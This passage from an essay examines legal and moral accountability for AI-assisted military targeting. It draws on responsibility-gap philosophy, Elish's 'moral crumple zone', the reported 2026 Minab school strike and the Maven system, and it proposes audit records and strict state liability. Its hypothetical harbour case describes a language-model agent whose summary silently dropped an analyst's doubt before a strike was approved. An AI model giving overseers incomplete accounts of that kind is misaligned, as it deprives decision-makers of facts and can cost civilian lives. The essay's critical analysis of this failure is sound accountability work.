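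The state could still deny the breach. According to Just Security, hitting an object that is in fact civilian breaches the rule of distinction, and failing to do everything feasible to verify a target is a separate breach. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful satisfies the rule of distinction. The watch officer's belief was reasonable given what was on the screen, but the headquarters had the analyst's report. If courts considered only the belief of the person who approved the strike, a state could reduce its liability by letting software keep awkward facts from that person. It makes more sense to judge the state by what the organisation knew or could easily have found out.

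Finding a court that can hear a claim against a state is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

Victims might sue the supplier instead, but American law makes this difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected suppliers that build military equipment to reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and warn it of dangers they know about. This defence fits a language-model agent badly, because no specification lists the summaries it will write. But the law also excludes claims arising from combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a case on that ground that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the government and companies involved in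 building the Aegis system.

The government can enforce its contract with the supplier, but the contract may not require what soldiers think it does. If it requires only "summaries of intelligence reports", the supplier met it even if the summary left out doubts stated in the reports. The headquarters needed summaries that kept every doubt, so the contract had to require that explicitly.

### The responsibility gap

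The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because that person could know and control what it would do. But a machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly answer for some of the harm they do.

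Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the people killed in it. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less they determine what it chooses. Blaming the commander would be unfair, because he or she could neither foresee nor control the choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

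The most common reply is that commanders answer for what they choose to field. An officer who fires a howitzer can't predict exactly where each shell will land, but knows roughly how far shells scatter and answers for firing near a village. In a version of this reply, *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose that an authority set a tolerable rate of error, as regulators do for engineered structures. The builder is to blame if the machine falls short of that standard, and the user if they use it outside the conditions it was built for. If everybody has done their part and someone dies anyway, there may be nobody to blame, as with some deaths when a well-built bridge collapses.

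The reply works well for risks that people measured or could have measured. It is weaker when an agent makes a kind of mistake that careful testers had no reason to look for. The commander may have expected surprises in general, but that is a weak reason to blame him or her for this particular one.

Warehouse 4 differs from such cases because the missing field for doubt was an ordinary design fault that a competent person could have found. Several people each failed in a modest way, and none did enough to seem responsible for eleven deaths. Large organisations had this problem long before they had computers. Agents make it worse by spreading one decision over more steps and leaving fewer people who remember any of them.

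Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas an officer approved this strike, so formally there is someone to hold responsible. But if Davidovic is right that such an approval may explain little about the outcome, the officer's signature doesn't show that the officer deserves the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

That officer may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, despite having had only limited control, and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

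One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. The valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the state of the reactor. Early accounts put much of the blame on them.

The watch officer is also at risk of blame. The log would show the officer's name, the time and the click on "approve", while the deletion of the analyst's doubt would be one line among thousands of messages between agents. An investigator who began with the click might conclude within a day that the officer had failed to check.

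Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator. If the analyst's report had been one click away and the officer had had ten quiet minutes, the officer would deserve some of the blame. A fair inquiry would ask how many officers of similar experience would have approved the strike given the same screen and time. If eighteen out of twenty would have, punishing this officer would not prevent the next mistake.

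### The school at Minab

The most serious real case so far occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that local authorities counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, and accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the compound.

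ProPublica reported that President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. But a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible, and no other party to the war is known to use Tomahawk missiles. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran relied partly on those two points when it attributed the strike to the United States in September, so its attribution isn't fully independent of the inquiry. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and wasn't hit by a missile aimed at the naval base next door.

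The building had once been part of that base, which belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted walls. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military site. The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that didn't show the school. This seems inconsistent with the 2018 image, unless the military's imagery was less detailed or older than reported.

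Several people may also have had reason to doubt the database. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. According to NDTV, cuts had reduced Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Such a review wasn't mandatory. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that US forces also acted on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. A stale database entry and a false report about a commander could both have played a part.

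Officials told Bloomberg that the misclassified site went into Palantir's Maven Smart System with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has reportedly since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had previously promised one.

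Other accounts give AI a smaller role. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed the strike on human error. Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

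The database error predated the war by years, and staff could have copied it onto a target list by hand without Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners had reportedly relied on an outdated map. Maven may still have contributed by helping staff approve more than 1,000 targets in a day and by giving them false confidence that the data had been checked. The evidence for this comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. No public account shows that a language-model agent handled the Minab entry.

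As in the Warehouse 4 case, an analyst recorded the fact that mattered, but it never reached the people who approved the strike. At Minab, the apparent cause was a missing connection between two systems. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military now hopes AI will close such gaps. An agent with permission to search both systems might have found the 2019 note.

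Just Security argues that using years-old data on a fixed site is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It considers a war crimes conviction under the Rome Statute unlikely and dereliction of duty the more realistic charge. But it published this analysis before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, and it assumed that nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

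The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That describes recklessness, which could meet the standard in the Galić case but probably not Article 30. Much depends on how specific the warnings were. A general notice that target files were old would have warned commanders that some strikes might go wrong, while a note on this file would have warned them about this strike in particular.

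The mission's findings aren't binding. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the White House criticized the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the experts, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The International Criminal Court could hear a case only if Iran or the United States accepted its jurisdiction, or if the Security Council referred the matter. The United States can veto a referral.

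The Pentagon has released no findings from the inquiry. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted results in April, Cohen reports. By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out after a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

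In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said top officials intended to delay the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require it to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also calls for the report's release. The report was still not public by early December.

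### Records for an investigation

The Minab inquiry had to trace a file through databases and interviews. Linked agents would leave more evidence, provided somebody had decided beforehand what to keep. Each of the main legal questions calls for a different record:

| Question | Record needed | Use in the harbour case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the officer know? | An image of the screen, the files opened and the time spent on each | Shows that "civilian use unconfirmed" never appeared |
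| Did anybody override a warning? | Every warning, with the name and reason of whoever dismissed it | Separates a reckless choice from an unseen risk |
| What could the force have found out? | The databases each agent searched, and those it couldn't reach | Shows that the analyst's report was available |
| Who set the system up? | Changes to formats and permissions, with names | Identifies who approved a list with no field for doubt |
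| Could anyone have foreseen the fault? | A working copy of the model, instructions and memory as they were that day, and the test results | Lets investigators repeat the step |
| Did the command act on earlier errors? | Reports of similar mistakes and any later fixes | Shows whether it left a known fault in place |

The working copy of the agent is the easiest of these to lose, because the Pentagon wants new models within thirty days of their release and a supplier may withdraw the old one. Investigators need the copy because a log shows that the agent dropped the doubt but not how likely it was to do so. Suppose they give the copy the same forty reports 1,000 times. If it drops the doubt once, the true rate may be about 0.1%. A set of 300 tests would miss a fault that rare roughly 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), so it would be unfair to blame the testers. If it drops the doubt 200 times, either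 the tests were nothing like real use or somebody ignored the results.

Investigators would also have to restore the agent's memory exactly as it was before the strike, and the logs of all three headquarters would have to use a common clock. If the battery's clock ran four minutes slow, its strike option might seem to come before the list that prompted it.

Investigators will need more than software logs. Nobody knows why some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old data, and the explanation is more likely to be in training slides, emails and conversations than in the software. The command under investigation also shouldn't be the only one to hold the records. One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews about Minab, so that only a handful of officers could see material that might have helped others avoid similar mistakes. If records were copied automatically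 to an inspector general, a command couldn't lose or withhold the only copy.

### Owners, logs, inquiries and compensation

Naming an owner for each delegation would make discipline workable. If an order makes a particular major responsible for ensuring that no agent deletes a doubt from a strike list, the major has a known duty, as Article 92 requires. But an owner without power would just be one more person blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. The major must be able to inspect the agents, refuse an update and switch off the function, and the officer who appoints the major must answer for providing the time and staff to do the job.

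Preserved logs support every legal route to accountability, and a mandatory inquiry would ensure that someone examines them. US policy already requires an investigation whenever there is a credible allegation of a violation, according to Just Security. The policy could also require a deadline, an investigator from outside the command and an unclassified summary.

It would also have to specify what the inquiry must decide. In December an Army inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait recommended no disciplinary action. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* explains that the inquiry examined the facts, not whether anyone was guilty of misconduct, which would have required a different kind of inquiry. A similar inquiry into the harbour strike could accurately describe the deletion of the doubt without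 deciding who should have prevented it.

Victims can be compensated without any of these findings. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that states be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons. Victims would have to prove the violation and the harm, but not that anyone had acted intentionally or carelessly. Her later article *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts in war, whatever the weapon. The extension matters for agents that only make recommendations, because a scheme limited to autonomous weapons would not cover a strike that an officer approved, like the one on Warehouse 4.

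States have made such payments voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. At that average of about $249,000 per victim, the eleven deaths at the harbour would cost about $2.7 million. A liability of that size could also change how headquarters work. If skipping a check on doubtful buildings raised the chance of such a strike by one percentage point, it would add about $27,000 in expected cost, which would pay for many hours of an analyst's time.

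This incentive is weak if the money comes from the national treasury rather than the commander's budget. A rich state might also treat the payments as permission to cause more harm, or use them to avoid an inquiry. States are unlikely to accept a binding scheme that makes them pay an enemy's civilians, and somebody would have to verify deaths in places the paying state can't visit. According to Yeni Şafak's *UN finds 'reasonable grounds' for US war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission called for full reparations after the Minab findings. It also called for other countries to seek accountability through universal jurisdiction, which lets their courts try certain crimes wherever they took place.

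A prosecutor in such a court would need to prove what particular officers knew, and most of that evidence is in files the Pentagon has not released. Under Crootof's broader scheme, the families in Minab would need to show only that an American missile killed their relatives. They could receive payment while investigators were still working out what Maven had contributed.
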